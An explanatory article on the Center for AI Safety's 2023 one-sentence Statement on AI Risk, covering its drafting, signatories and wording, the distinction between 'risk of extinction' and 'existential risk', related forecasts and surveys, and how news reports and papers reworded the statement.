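# Misquoting the Center for AI Safety statement: "risk of extinction" and "existential risk"

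## What the statement says and how it was written

The Statement on AI Risk is a one-sentence public declaration about the dangers of artificial intelligence. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, published it on 30 May 2023 with the signatures of several hundred scientists, company heads and public figures. The first signatories listed are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award in computing for their work on neural networks, followed by the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

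Journalists, politicians and researchers often describe the statement as a warning of "existential risk", a phrase it does not contain. Specialists usually define an existential risk as the risk of any event that would permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential, and some such events would leave people alive. Whether the substitution matters depends on the statement's exact wording.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence of 22 words, counting "societal-scale" as one: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

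### The sentence, phrase by phrase

The statement opens with a modest word, "mitigating", which means making a risk smaller. The signatories didn't ask for a ban, a pause or any particular law, and they endorsed "a" global priority, one among several. David Krueger, the machine-learning professor who had the idea for the statement, has since gone much further in his own name. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, Krueger (2026) argued that the main step must be an international ban on developing more powerful AI, and that other measures would not reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Signing the 2023 statement did not mean agreeing to that, although his title closely follows its wording, with "overriding" in place of "global".

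The phrase "the risk of extinction" implies that some risk exists, since there is no point in mitigating a risk of zero. It doesn't specify how large the risk is or when extinction might happen. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a hundred can sign in good faith, and so can someone who thinks extinction is more likely than not (Krueger's own view by 2026), as long as both think the danger deserves governments' attention. It would therefore be wrong to report that the signatories predicted extinction, whichever word is used for it.

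The statement does not specify whose extinction it means, because it omits the word "human", but the material released with it leaves little doubt that it means human extinction. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisation's director, Dan Hendrycks, urged companies and governments to confront the risk that future AIs "could pose a threat to human existence". His next sentence began with the statement's own opening words, about mitigating the risk of extinction from AI, so he was plainly referring to the same danger. Krueger also told Canadian members of parliament that he had worried since his student days that superintelligent AI, meaning AI much smarter than people in all areas, "could cause human extinction".

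The statement also omits "existential" and "catastrophic", two adjectives that writers on AI risk use often. Either would have broadened the sentence. "Catastrophic" includes disasters that kill a great many people but from which humanity can recover. "Existential", as specialists use the term, includes futures where humanity survives but never recovers its prospects.

"From AI" is the vaguest part. It covers both a machine that escapes human control and a terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a virus, without indicating which the signatories had in mind. On the day the statement was released, Deutsche Welle's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the sentence did not specify what the risks were, how severe the signatories thought them, how to reduce them or who should do it. The complaint about severity goes too far, because extinction is about as severe as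 an outcome can be, though the text does lack a likelihood. The other complaints are fair. A professor of AI made much the same point that week in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, writing that such wording was bound to cause alarm and that its authors should probably be more specific.

Hendrycks gave some specifics outside the statement. Bova reported in *Entrepreneur* that Hendrycks had emailed CBS a list of several routes to "societal-scale risks from AI": bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics, misinformation on a global scale, and a dependence on AI that could make the systems hard to shut down. Societal-scale risks are the wider class of danger named in the second half of the statement, and misinformation alone is not an obvious route to extinction. Presenting the list as the statement's account of how extinction would happen adds something that was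 not in the text the signatories saw.

The second half of the statement uses the word "other" to place extinction from AI among "societal-scale risks", next to pandemics and nuclear war. "Societal-scale risk" is the Center's own term, and its stated mission is to reduce such risk from AI. The comparison is about priority, so a signatory need not believe that a pandemic or a nuclear war could kill everyone, or that the three dangers are equally likely. The headline on the Center's press release was looser, describing the risk of extinction from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War". Readers could also come away from the sentence thinking more about the comparison than about the word "extinction", as the security expert Bruce Schneier, who signed, later said he had done.

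### Who wrote it, and why it is so short

Krueger told the Canadian MPs, "I initiated a statement", and repeated its wording almost exactly. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Center for AI Safety credits Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, with the idea of using a single sentence instead of a longer letter to draw broader agreement. A week after publication, the Center's *AI Safety Newsletter* described the text as "written by the Center for AI Safety", without naming a drafter.

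A short text gathers more names because every further claim or demand is one more thing for somebody to object to. In March 2023, before the statement appeared, the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with AI, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed, but Roose (2023) pointed out in the *New York Times* article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that few of them worked at the leading laboratories. The head of a laboratory who signs a call for a pause must then explain why the laboratory has not paused. Hendrycks told Roose that he had wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the nature of the risks and about the remedies, and that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message.

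None of this explains why the statement says "extinction" rather than "catastrophe" or "existential risk", and no explanation from Krueger or Hendrycks has come to light. Krueger came closest when he told the MPs that, for most of his time in the field, the risk of human extinction from AI was "a taboo topic" and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. Hendrycks described the statement to the *Times* as a "coming-out" for people in the industry who had voiced such worries only in private. If the purpose was to let people speak openly about a taboo subject, its plain name would serve better than a term of art. That is an inference from what the two men said about the project, and they may have had other reasons. "Extinction" is also a word that every newspaper reader knows.

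The organisers began with a few well-known researchers, including Hinton, and the text then went to the big laboratories, where employees signed it. Other groups helped. *Doom, Inc* (Brownell, 2023), an investigation for the Canadian business site The Logic, described an email that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, sent in late May with the 22-word statement attached. The subject line was "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei" (Dario Amodei is the head of Anthropic).

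One recipient was Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico. He had signed the pause letter, which was longer and made a concrete demand, but after considering the new statement he decided not to sign it. He told Brownell that he found the idea of AI wiping out humanity "anthropomorphic" and without much basis in science, and that his own worries were about jobs and personal data. He also found the comparison with pandemics manipulative so soon after COVID-19. Brena withheld his name largely because he read "extinction" as a real claim. His is only one case, but it counts against the view that the sentence was too bland to commit anyone to anything.

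More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication, and the Center confirmed the names by email or personal contact. The signatories included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. According to the press release, leaders from Meta had not signed. The most conspicuous absentee was Yann LeCun, who ran AI research there and had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

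The list kept growing after that. Bill Gates and the US congressman Ted Lieu appear near the top of the Center for AI Safety page in a 2024 printout and a January 2026 copy, but not near the top of a copy from 31 May 2023. A claim about who signed "in May 2023" therefore needs an early copy as evidence.

### The texts around the sentence

A four-sentence introduction appears above the statement on the Center's page, and people sometimes quote it as if it were part of the statement. The introduction is 78 words long, more than three times the length of the statement. In it, the Center wrote that it can be hard to voice concerns about "some of advanced AI's most severe risks", and that it hoped to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts take those risks seriously. Common knowledge here means that the experts would know about one another and know that everyone else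 knew too.

The introduction also refers to "the succinct statement below", which shows that the statement is a separate text. Confusing the two matters because the introduction's phrase "most severe risks" is plural and open-ended, and would surely include a permanent loss of human control that left everyone alive. "Existential risk" can therefore seem a fair summary to a writer who treats the introduction as part of the statement, but the case for using that term is weaker for the 22-word statement alone.

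The press release is further removed from the signatories, because the Center issued it and they did not sign it, but one detail bears on the choice of words. Hendrycks listed "malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" as immediate risks, then said that industry and governments must also confront the threat to human existence. Permanent disempowerment, in which people live on without control over their future, is a standard example of an existential catastrophe that is not extinction. Hendrycks may have meant something milder, since he called the risk immediate. Still, on launch day he listed disempowerment separately from extinction.

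The wording of the sentence itself is the same in every copy from 2023 to 2026. The *New York Times* added a comma after "risks" and full stops in "A.I.", which is newspaper style and doesn't change the meaning.

The introduction probably did not change after publication, although Deutsche Welle's report of 30 May 2023 quotes the phrase "some of AI's most severe risks" without the word "advanced", which appears in later copies of the page. Deutsche Welle probably dropped the word by mistake. Mendes (2023), a blogger who copied part of the introduction at 16:51 UTC on launch day, has "advanced" in that sentence, as do the ABC News report on the launch carried by Good Morning America and a Wayback Machine copy of the Center for AI Safety page from the following afternoon. Deutsche Welle also kept the word when it quoted the introduction's last sentence. An unannounced edit is still possible,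 because Tegmark's invitation, sent before publication, also had "AI's most severe risks". At most, the Center added one "advanced" within hours of publishing the page.

The page was headed "Statement on AI Risk" in May 2023 and still was on 15 January 2026. By 11 November 2026 the heading had become the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, above the same 22 words. The Center had already headed its press release "AI Extinction Statement" on the first day. The old title is correct for citing the page as it stood for at least the first two and a half years. Signatories in 2023 saw "AI Risk" at the top of the page rather than "AI Extinction Risk", and "AI risk" is broader than either "risk of extinction" or "existential risk".

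The word "existential" does not appear in either title, the introduction or the press release. However, the Center did use "x-risk", the usual abbreviation of "existential risk", when it announced the statement on an online forum the same day.

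## What extinction and existential risk mean, and where they differ

Extinction is the simpler of the two ideas. Humanity goes extinct when the last human dies. A war that killed seven billion people would not be extinction if the rest survived, and a worldwide loss of fertility would not be extinction until the last survivor died. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) draw both distinctions in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* and apply them to AI. Because people live all over the planet, and some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure, an argument that AI could cause extinction has to explain what would kill the last survivors as well as the first few billion.

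### The technical term and the everyday one

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its technical meaning in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A global risk affects all of humankind. A terminal risk kills its victims or cripples them beyond recovery. An existential risk is both global and terminal, and Bostrom defined it as the risk of an outcome that could "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

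The second half of that definition covers outcomes with survivors, which were a serious part of the idea from the beginning. Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes, and only the first, "bangs", consists of sudden disasters that wipe out intelligent life. In a "crunch", human life goes on but never develops into the far more capable civilisation he hoped for. In a "shriek", such a civilisation arises but achieves only a tiny part of the good that was possible, and in a "whimper" it gradually loses what made it valuable. Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs, but he gave shrieks a substantial probability.

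In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom used plainer names: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. Permanent stagnation means humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the highest level of technology it could attain. In a flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is irreparably bad. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently.

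In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. He distinguished three types of existential catastrophe, which are human extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value.

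In everyday English, "existential" usually means "concerning existence". An existential threat to a state could end it as a state, and managers call a threat to their company existential when they fear bankruptcy. Applied to humanity, the everyday phrase comes close to meaning extinction. A newspaper reader who has never heard of Bostrom may well take "existential risk from AI" to mean that AI might kill everybody, while a specialist will think of a wider range of outcomes.

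Some experts use the narrow sense too. In a report for RAND, an American research organisation, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) gave "existential risk" in brackets as another name for human extinction. They used "global catastrophic risk" for events that seriously harm or set back civilisation across the world. A reader who sees "x-risk" therefore has to check which sense the writer means.

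### Six outcomes compared

The table applies the strict meaning of extinction and the technical meaning of existential catastrophe to six imagined futures.

| Outcome | Human extinction? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies, and nothing carries on what people valued | Yes | Yes |
| A worldwide tyranny lasts for ever | No | Yes |
| Civilisation collapses and never recovers | No | Yes |
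| People survive but permanently lose control of the future to AI | No | Yes on most accounts; disputed if the future goes well |
| People die out, and minds that carry on what they valued succeed them | Yes | Disputed |
| A nuclear war kills a great many people, and humanity recovers | No | No |

The tyranny and the collapse count as existential catastrophes only because they are permanent. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade would be horrible but not existential, since humanity could eventually recover. A world government could become permanent if surveillance or mind control made rebellion impossible. A collapse could become permanent if earlier generations had used up the coal, oil and metals that are easiest to extract. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that permanence is hard to establish even after the event, because a society that has not recovered by a given date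 may still recover later.

Bostrom wrote that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan might be terminal for the cities it hit without permanently thwarting humanity's potential. He thought an all-out war between the United States and Russia might be existential, partly because nobody knew how severe the effects on the climate would be. The statement's term "nuclear war" covers both.

Loss of control to AI is harder to classify. People might stay numerous and prosperous while losing all influence over civilisation's direction. Sienicki and Sienicki count this as existential if the loss is permanent and large enough to curtail humanity's future, but concede that the judgement depends partly on which kinds of influence one thinks matter. Someone who believes that a benevolent AI would run the world better than people do could deny that anything of value had been lost. Anyone who thinks self-government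 is part of what makes a future good will disagree, but Bostrom's definition allows the denial because it depends on what the future could achieve and doesn't specify who must be in charge.

The two terms also differ on succession, when other beings take humanity's place. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, an essay written for the research group Convergence Analysis, collects what Bostrom and Ord wrote on this. Bostrom saw no reason to think that the biological concept of a species matches what people have reason to value, so it need not be a catastrophe if our descendants changed until they were no longer *Homo sapiens*. Ord wrote that if people somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" in his definition should include them. A species that evolved independently after people had gone would not count.

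In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher Émile Torres imagines natural selection slowly turning people into a new species that is wiser, fitter and kinder. *Homo sapiens* no longer exists, so a writer who equates existential risk with human extinction must call this happy outcome an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe can also happen without extinction. *'Humanity'*, a philosophical paper on the meaning of that word, cites Johann Frick's scenario in which the species survives but much of what people mean by "humanity" is lost.

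Gradual evolution is an easy case to classify, since nobody has to die early. A future in which AI kills everyone alive and then builds something admirable is much harder. In 2002, Bostrom left open whether a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people now living. Someone who cares mainly about those people will call the killing an existential catastrophe whatever AI builds afterward.

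### How the two probabilities relate

Suppose that human extinction always counts as an existential catastrophe. Every future in which humanity dies out is then also a future with an existential catastrophe, so the probability of existential catastrophe must be at least as high as the probability of extinction. The gap between them is the chance of an existential catastrophe that leaves survivors:

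P(existential catastrophe) = P(extinction) + P(existential catastrophe with survivors)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance that AI will cause human extinction and a 5% chance that it will permanently disempower people who survive, and thinks no other existential catastrophe from AI is possible. Her figure for existential risk from AI is then 7%. Reporting that as a 7% chance of extinction would more than triple her estimate of extinction risk.

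The forecaster's 2% and 5% can be added only because the example specifies that the 5% covers futures with survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki define existential catastrophe as at least one of three outcomes (extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment), and they warn that these can overlap. If one of the forecaster's five percentage points covered futures in which AI first took control and later killed everyone, that point would already be part of her 2% for extinction, and the total would be 6%.

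Existential risk can be smaller than extinction risk if worthy successors might replace humanity. Suppose a second invented forecaster also puts extinction at 2%, but in 1.5 of those two points worthy successors take over, which he does not regard as a catastrophe. He puts permanent disempowerment with survivors at 0.5%. His existential risk is the remaining 0.5% for extinction plus 0.5% for disempowerment, or 1%, which is half his figure for extinction. The usual claim that existential risk is the larger number therefore depends on a moral assumption about what may replace humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki class extinction as existential because they explicitly assume it would also end humanity's prospects, and they add that an analyst who counts successors would have to revise the classification.

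A smaller exception comes from Bostrom's later definition of existential risk, which refers to "premature" extinction. Extinction would not be premature if our descendants died out in the very distant future because the universe had run out of usable energy. This exception doesn't affect forecasts about AI in the coming century.

### What forecasters and surveys have measured

Published numbers on AI risk are difficult to compare because researchers have asked about different outcomes, often under the same name. The largest forecasting exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, asked about something other than existential risk, despite its title. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people. Eighty were "superforecasters", with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 89 were experts, mostly on particular dangers.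 They made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their answers, and could win money for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning.

The organisers asked separately about catastrophe and extinction. They defined catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. They counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction, which is slightly wider than the word's strict meaning. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, from all causes. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

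Neither question measured existential risk in the technical sense, and the figure for it need not lie between those for catastrophe and extinction. A pandemic that killed 15% of humanity would count as a catastrophe in the tournament even if the world recovered within a generation. A permanent AI takeover that killed no one would count as neither, although most specialists would call it existential.

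The probability rule is still useful for comparing such figures. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement noticed that the tournament's experts on nuclear risk put extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, while Ord put existential risk from nuclear war by 2120 at 0.1%. Extinction is usually assumed to be the narrower outcome, and the experts were considering a shorter period, so their higher number must reflect a real disagreement about nuclear war. The comparison is less clear for AI, because an unknown part of the gap between Ord's 10% and the superforecasters' 0.38% could come from his counting futures with survivors.

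The format of the question affected the public's estimates more than its choice of noun did. When FRI asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds instead of a percentage, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million, a larger effect than the researchers had expected. Nobody has shown that question format affects experts as strongly.

Later work on the tournament has not settled who was right about the long run. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. Participants made their last forecasts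 a month before the release of ChatGPT, so the numbers reflect opinion in 2022.

Other forecasters have set different thresholds for extinction. On the prediction site Metaculus, "near extinction" required the population to fall by at least 95% within 25 years, which could leave about 400 million people alive. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* lists the site's September 2023 estimates for AI as 3.39% for near extinction by 2100 and 6.16% for a catastrophe, defined as the loss of a tenth of humanity within five years.

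*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which the research group AI Impacts combined two outcomes in a single question. Some respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Others estimated the probability of the same outcome within the next 100 years, or only as a result of people failing to control advanced AI. Depending on the version, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability above 10%. The first version, which had no time limit, received 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

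No one can work out a figure for extinction alone from those answers, because a researcher worried only that AI would kill everyone and one worried only that it would rule over healthy survivors could both have written 20%. The combined outcome is much closer to existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, but Grace and colleagues headed that part of their paper with a question about how likely AI is to cause "human extinction".

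Other writers have relabelled the results in both directions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the researchers' mean for the next hundred years as a 14.4% "extinction risk", leaving out disempowerment. It also warns that people use "doom" to mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. The personal estimates it lists, such as Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20% and Dan Hendrycks's of more than 80%, may not be about the same event.

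Two papers reused the survey question and called its subject existential risk. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a self-selected audience at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% before the event. That is about three times the researchers' mean, but the organisers had changed the wording slightly and asked people to choose a range instead of giving any number. In November, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reported the results of asking 241 AI models the question. Different writers have thus presented answers to one survey question as statistics about "extinction" or "existential risk".

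### Whether to keep the terms apart

One way to avoid confusion is to use "existential risk" to mean the risk of humanity's extinction, which is how most people already understand it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) proposed this as the term's primary meaning in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, though they knew that philosophers such as Ord define it more widely. They argued that the debate about AI is mostly about extinction, and that people on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" without saying whether they mean different things. One of their examples was a 2023 overview of AI risks by Hendrycks and colleagues, which used both "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" without distinguishing them. Under this definition, the Center's text is a statement about existential risk, and Swoboda and colleagues call it that.

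The proposal has the advantage of matching ordinary English. But much of the evidence for it is that writers fail to define their terms, which is at least as good a reason to define them as to narrow one of them. The proposal would also leave permanent tyranny, unrecoverable collapse and disempowerment without a common name, though many researchers study them together.

Sienicki and Sienicki keep the wide sense of "existential AI risk" and reserve "AI extinction risk" for the death of all human beings. They argue that the outcomes need different evidence. Showing that AI could cause extinction requires explaining why every scattered group of survivors would die. Permanent disempowerment could happen without any disaster, but a writer would have to explain why people could never regain control. Using one word for both makes it possible to slide from evidence that AI might do serious harm to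 the much stronger conclusion that it might eliminate humanity. Theirs is the better argument where precision matters, though general readers would have to learn a distinction that everyday English doesn't make.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who signed the statement, distinguishes existential risks by how they cause catastrophe. Decisive risk comes from a sudden event, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI. In accumulative risk, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken political and economic institutions until some shock causes a collapse that society cannot reverse. She separates the two because warnings about existential risk usually focus on the sudden event, which makes present harms look like a rival concern when they could be the early stages of the same catastrophe.

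Her distinction is separate from the one between extinction and survival, since a sudden takeover might leave people alive and a slow decline might end with nobody left. But she uses "existential" in the wide sense, for both human extinction and damage from which civilisation could never recover.

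## How news reports and commentators changed the word

Many of the first headlines about the statement kept the word "extinction". Roose in the *New York Times* and Deutsche Welle both put "risk of extinction" in quotation marks, as did Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*. The BBC's headline was *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*. The *Guardian* headline on Abdul (2023), *Risk of extinction by AI should be global priority, say experts*, stayed close to the statement's wording.

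Some reporters also described the statement without using "existential" in the text. Engadget never used the word. Deutsche Welle used "existential threat" only for a separate argument by Bengio, which the Center had discussed before the launch. The news agency AP opened with the "perils" that AI poses to humankind and gave the sentence immediately afterwards. WHYY's *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI*, on a Philadelphia public radio site, began with the fear that AI models might "take control over humans or destroy the world". That opening covers more than extinction, though it doesn't use "existential".

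Reports that used "existential" often did so a line or two below the headline, where reporters described the warning in their own words. The table compares four of these reports with four others from launch week: Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* for Australia's ABC, PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, The Decoder's *Existential risk* and Fox News' *Next generation arms race could cause 'extinction' event*.

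| Report | Key words of the headline | The reporter's own first description |
|---|---|---|
| Roose | "Risk of Extinction" | "an existential threat to humanity" |
| BBC | "extinction" | "the extinction of humanity" |
| Deutsche Welle | "risk of extinction" | None before the quotation |
| Engadget | "risk of extinction" | "the risks posed by artificial intelligence" |
| Vincent | "risk of extinction from AI" | "a potential existential threat to humanity" |
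| PopSci | "AI doomsday warning" | "potential existential risks for humanity" |
| The Decoder | "Existential risk" | "extreme AI risks" |
| Fox News | "'extinction' event" | "an existential threat to humanity" |

All eight quote the sentence correctly, so anyone who read past the opening could see what the signatories had signed. They are only a selection, and no count of how often coverage of the statement used "extinction" or "existential" has come to light. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a content analysis of AI news from several world regions, put 7.24% of its articles in a category called "Existential Risks", against 50.6% for societal risks. But it counted topics, so an article that mentioned only extinction could land in the same category as one that mentioned only existential threats.

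### Four kinds of change

No press report has turned up that misquoted the statement by putting "existential" inside quotation marks. The closest is PopSci's subheading, which said the signatories proclaimed an "extinction crisis", in quotation marks. The statement neither mentions nor proclaims a crisis, though the subheading did keep the word "extinction". Complaints that the press misquoted the statement are therefore mostly about paraphrases.

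Paraphrases that use the word "existential" are easy to find. On 31 May, Michigan Public's *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed* (2023) described the statement as a stark warning that AI "poses an existential threat to humanity". A week later, the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Q&A* (2023) described it as a warning of "a potentially existential threat". Both then quoted the sentence. A Fox News caption under a photo of Sam Altman said he had signed a statement "saying that AI poses an existential threat to humanity", without quoting the statement itself. The article quoted it correctly further down, where someone who only looked at the pictures would miss it.

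The third kind is milder. Time magazine called the text the company heads' "most unified statement yet about the existential risks to humanity", quoted the sentence, and told readers that this was the whole letter. It used "existential" to describe the topic and gave the signatories' position in their own words. Fortune (2023) used "the technology's existential risks" in much the same way, but took more liberty with the introduction above the statement, turning the Center's reference to AI's "most severe risks" into "potentially world-ending capabilities". This kind of framing is hard to distinguish from a paraphrase, and Roose's opening sentence could count as either.

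Some titles also changed the wording. The Science Media Centre, a British office that supplies journalists with comments from scientists, titled its page on the Statement on AI Risk *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*. The page linked to the original at the bottom but never gave the full sentence, although one of the experts quoted half of it. A title like this spreads further than a paraphrase because people copy titles into bibliographies. Swoboda and colleagues correctly listed the page under its published title in 2025, but a reader of their reference list sees "the existential threat of AI" without the original sentence to check it against.

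### The organisers and their critics

The people behind the statement also mixed the terms. The Center's forum announcement on launch day quoted the sentence exactly, but the Center also wrote there that it hoped the statement would "bring AI x-risk further into the overton window", meaning the range of ideas people can discuss in public without seeming eccentric. A signatory later commented under the post that the statement had done this, and also used the term "x-risk".

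Hendrycks used both terms when he told Fox News that everybody was in the same boat "with respect to existential risk and the risk of extinction". He could have meant two dangers or one. Another remark in the interview suggests that he had two outcomes in mind, at least loosely. He said that losing control to AI could make people "like a second-class species or go the way of the Neanderthals", and a second-class species would still be alive. But in an email to Vincent he mentioned only "serious risks of human extinction", so it remains unclear whether he meant different things by the two terms.

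Some critics also treated the two terms as interchangeable. The computer scientist Andrew Ng replied to the statement the following week in a letter headed "Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!" He quoted the sentence correctly, though he credited it to "safe.org" (the Center's address is safe.ai). He used "existential" in the heading to mean the same as "extinction" in the text, and his argument didn't depend on the wider sense of the word. He saw real risks in bias, job losses and concentrated power, but could not see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction", and he promised to talk to people who thought it could.

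### Why writers made the change

None of these writers explained the choice, so the causes can only be inferred. The press release can't be the direct source, because it doesn't contain the word.

The everyday sense of "existential" is probably the main reason the word changed. The experts in the Science Media Centre's round-up switched between "existential risk" and "extinction", and if academics treat the terms as synonyms, reporters on a deadline will too. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing, wrote of the "existential risk of extinction from AI". The philosopher Carissa Véliz contrasted "huge destruction short of existential risk" with the possibility "that we face extinction". Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor of IT, answered a question about existential risk by asking whether superintelligent aliens with internet access could find a way to eliminate humans.

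But the everyday sense of "existential" varies. Thomas also called the danger from climate heating "undoubtedly existential", and the *Columbia Journalism Review* praised the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* for bringing an "explicitly existential lens" to climate change. The *Bulletin*'s editor, John Mecklin, had explained his priorities by saying that if people ignored the existential issues, "there won't be a civilization" in which other issues could play out. He was describing the collapse of civilisation, which a great many people could survive.

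Dislike of repetition must explain some of the rest. The word "extinction" was in Vincent's headline, his first sentence and Hendrycks's email, and Vincent wrote "existential threat" in his second paragraph. Fox News is an even clearer case. It opened by reporting Hendrycks's view that an AI arms race could create "an existential threat to humanity", then immediately quoted his actual words, "AI could pose the risk of extinction".

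People were also using the word "existential" about AI before the statement came out. The BBC noted that coverage of the "supposed 'existential' threat from AI" had snowballed since March 2023, when the pause letter came out. Time reported that Yann LeCun had already dismissed warnings of an "existential risk". Researchers had long called their field "existential risk", and a reporter who covered the statement as the latest episode in that debate would naturally use the same term.

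Some of the confusion may come from the Center's other material. The BBC listed four disaster scenarios from the Center's website: weaponised AI, misinformation that destabilises society, power concentrated in regimes that watch and censor everybody, and "enfeeblement", in which people become as dependent on machines as those in the film *Wall-E*. People survive in the last two. Oscar Mendez Maldonado, a robotics lecturer, told the Science Media Centre that the signed document was "significantly more nuanced" than the headlines, and that it warned about chemical weapons and other misuse. The 22-word statement contains no such warnings, so he had probably read the website as part of it.

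Summaries spread the change further. The Digital Speaker's *It is official* kept "human extinction" in its heading, but its summary of the BBC report was that experts "warn of existential threats". For PulseAugur's *AI extinction risk mitigation urged as global priority*, Google's Gemini model produced the summary from two social-media posts, both of which quoted the statement exactly. In the summary, "a prominent AI researcher" states that "mitigating existential risks" should be a global priority. The software replaced "extinction" with "existential", turned one risk into several, and attributed the statement to one unnamed person instead of hundreds of signatories.

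### Speeches, papers and reference pages

Officials seem to repeat the statement's wording more accurately in prepared speeches. Speaking to reporters in launch week, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that people would be concerned by "reports that AI poses existential risks, like pandemics or nuclear wars". This changes the comparison as well as the word, because the statement calls pandemics and nuclear war societal-scale risks. Hardly any pandemic would be existential in either sense. In September, Sunak's deputy, Oliver Dowden, used the statement's own words at the UN General Assembly, as Druzin (2025) recorded in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. Druzin, a legal scholar who had signed the statement, also wrote of a "species-ending existential catastrophe", where "species-ending" makes clear that "existential" refers to extinction. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going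 rogue?*, likewise found the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" echoed in a speech to the European Parliament, although their own review is about "existential AI-risks".

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review written for governments, quotes the first half of the statement exactly in a passage on loss of control. The passage lists "marginalisation or extinction of humanity" as possible outcomes, separating two things that "existential" would cover together. It also reports that loss of control was among the concerns that led people to sign. That is surely true of many signatories, but the statement does not say how AI might cause extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) similarly quotes the statement exactly but adds a cause, using it as evidence of agreement in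 the field about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

Most of the academic examples from 2025 and 2026 are of the milder kind, in which the quotation is exact but the heading is broader. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, quotes the sentence in full ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster). *The AI Risk Spectrum*, whose subtitle includes "Existential Threats", prints the sentence as a free-standing quotation with the statement's original title. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also quotes both the sentence and the title correctly, and argues that the warning deserves attention partly because many of the experts who signed it were independent of industry.

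*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, replaces "risk of extinction" with "existential risk" in its abstract. One of their survey questions asked a Harvard audience how far they agreed with the statement, quoted word for word. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, agreement rose from 93% to 96%. The abstract reports that 96% agreed that "mitigating AI existential risk should be a global priority". It uses the same term for the combined question about extinction or disempowerment, which, unlike the statement, includes futures with survivors. Kestin and Soares did not ask the audience whether preventing disempowerment should be a global priority.

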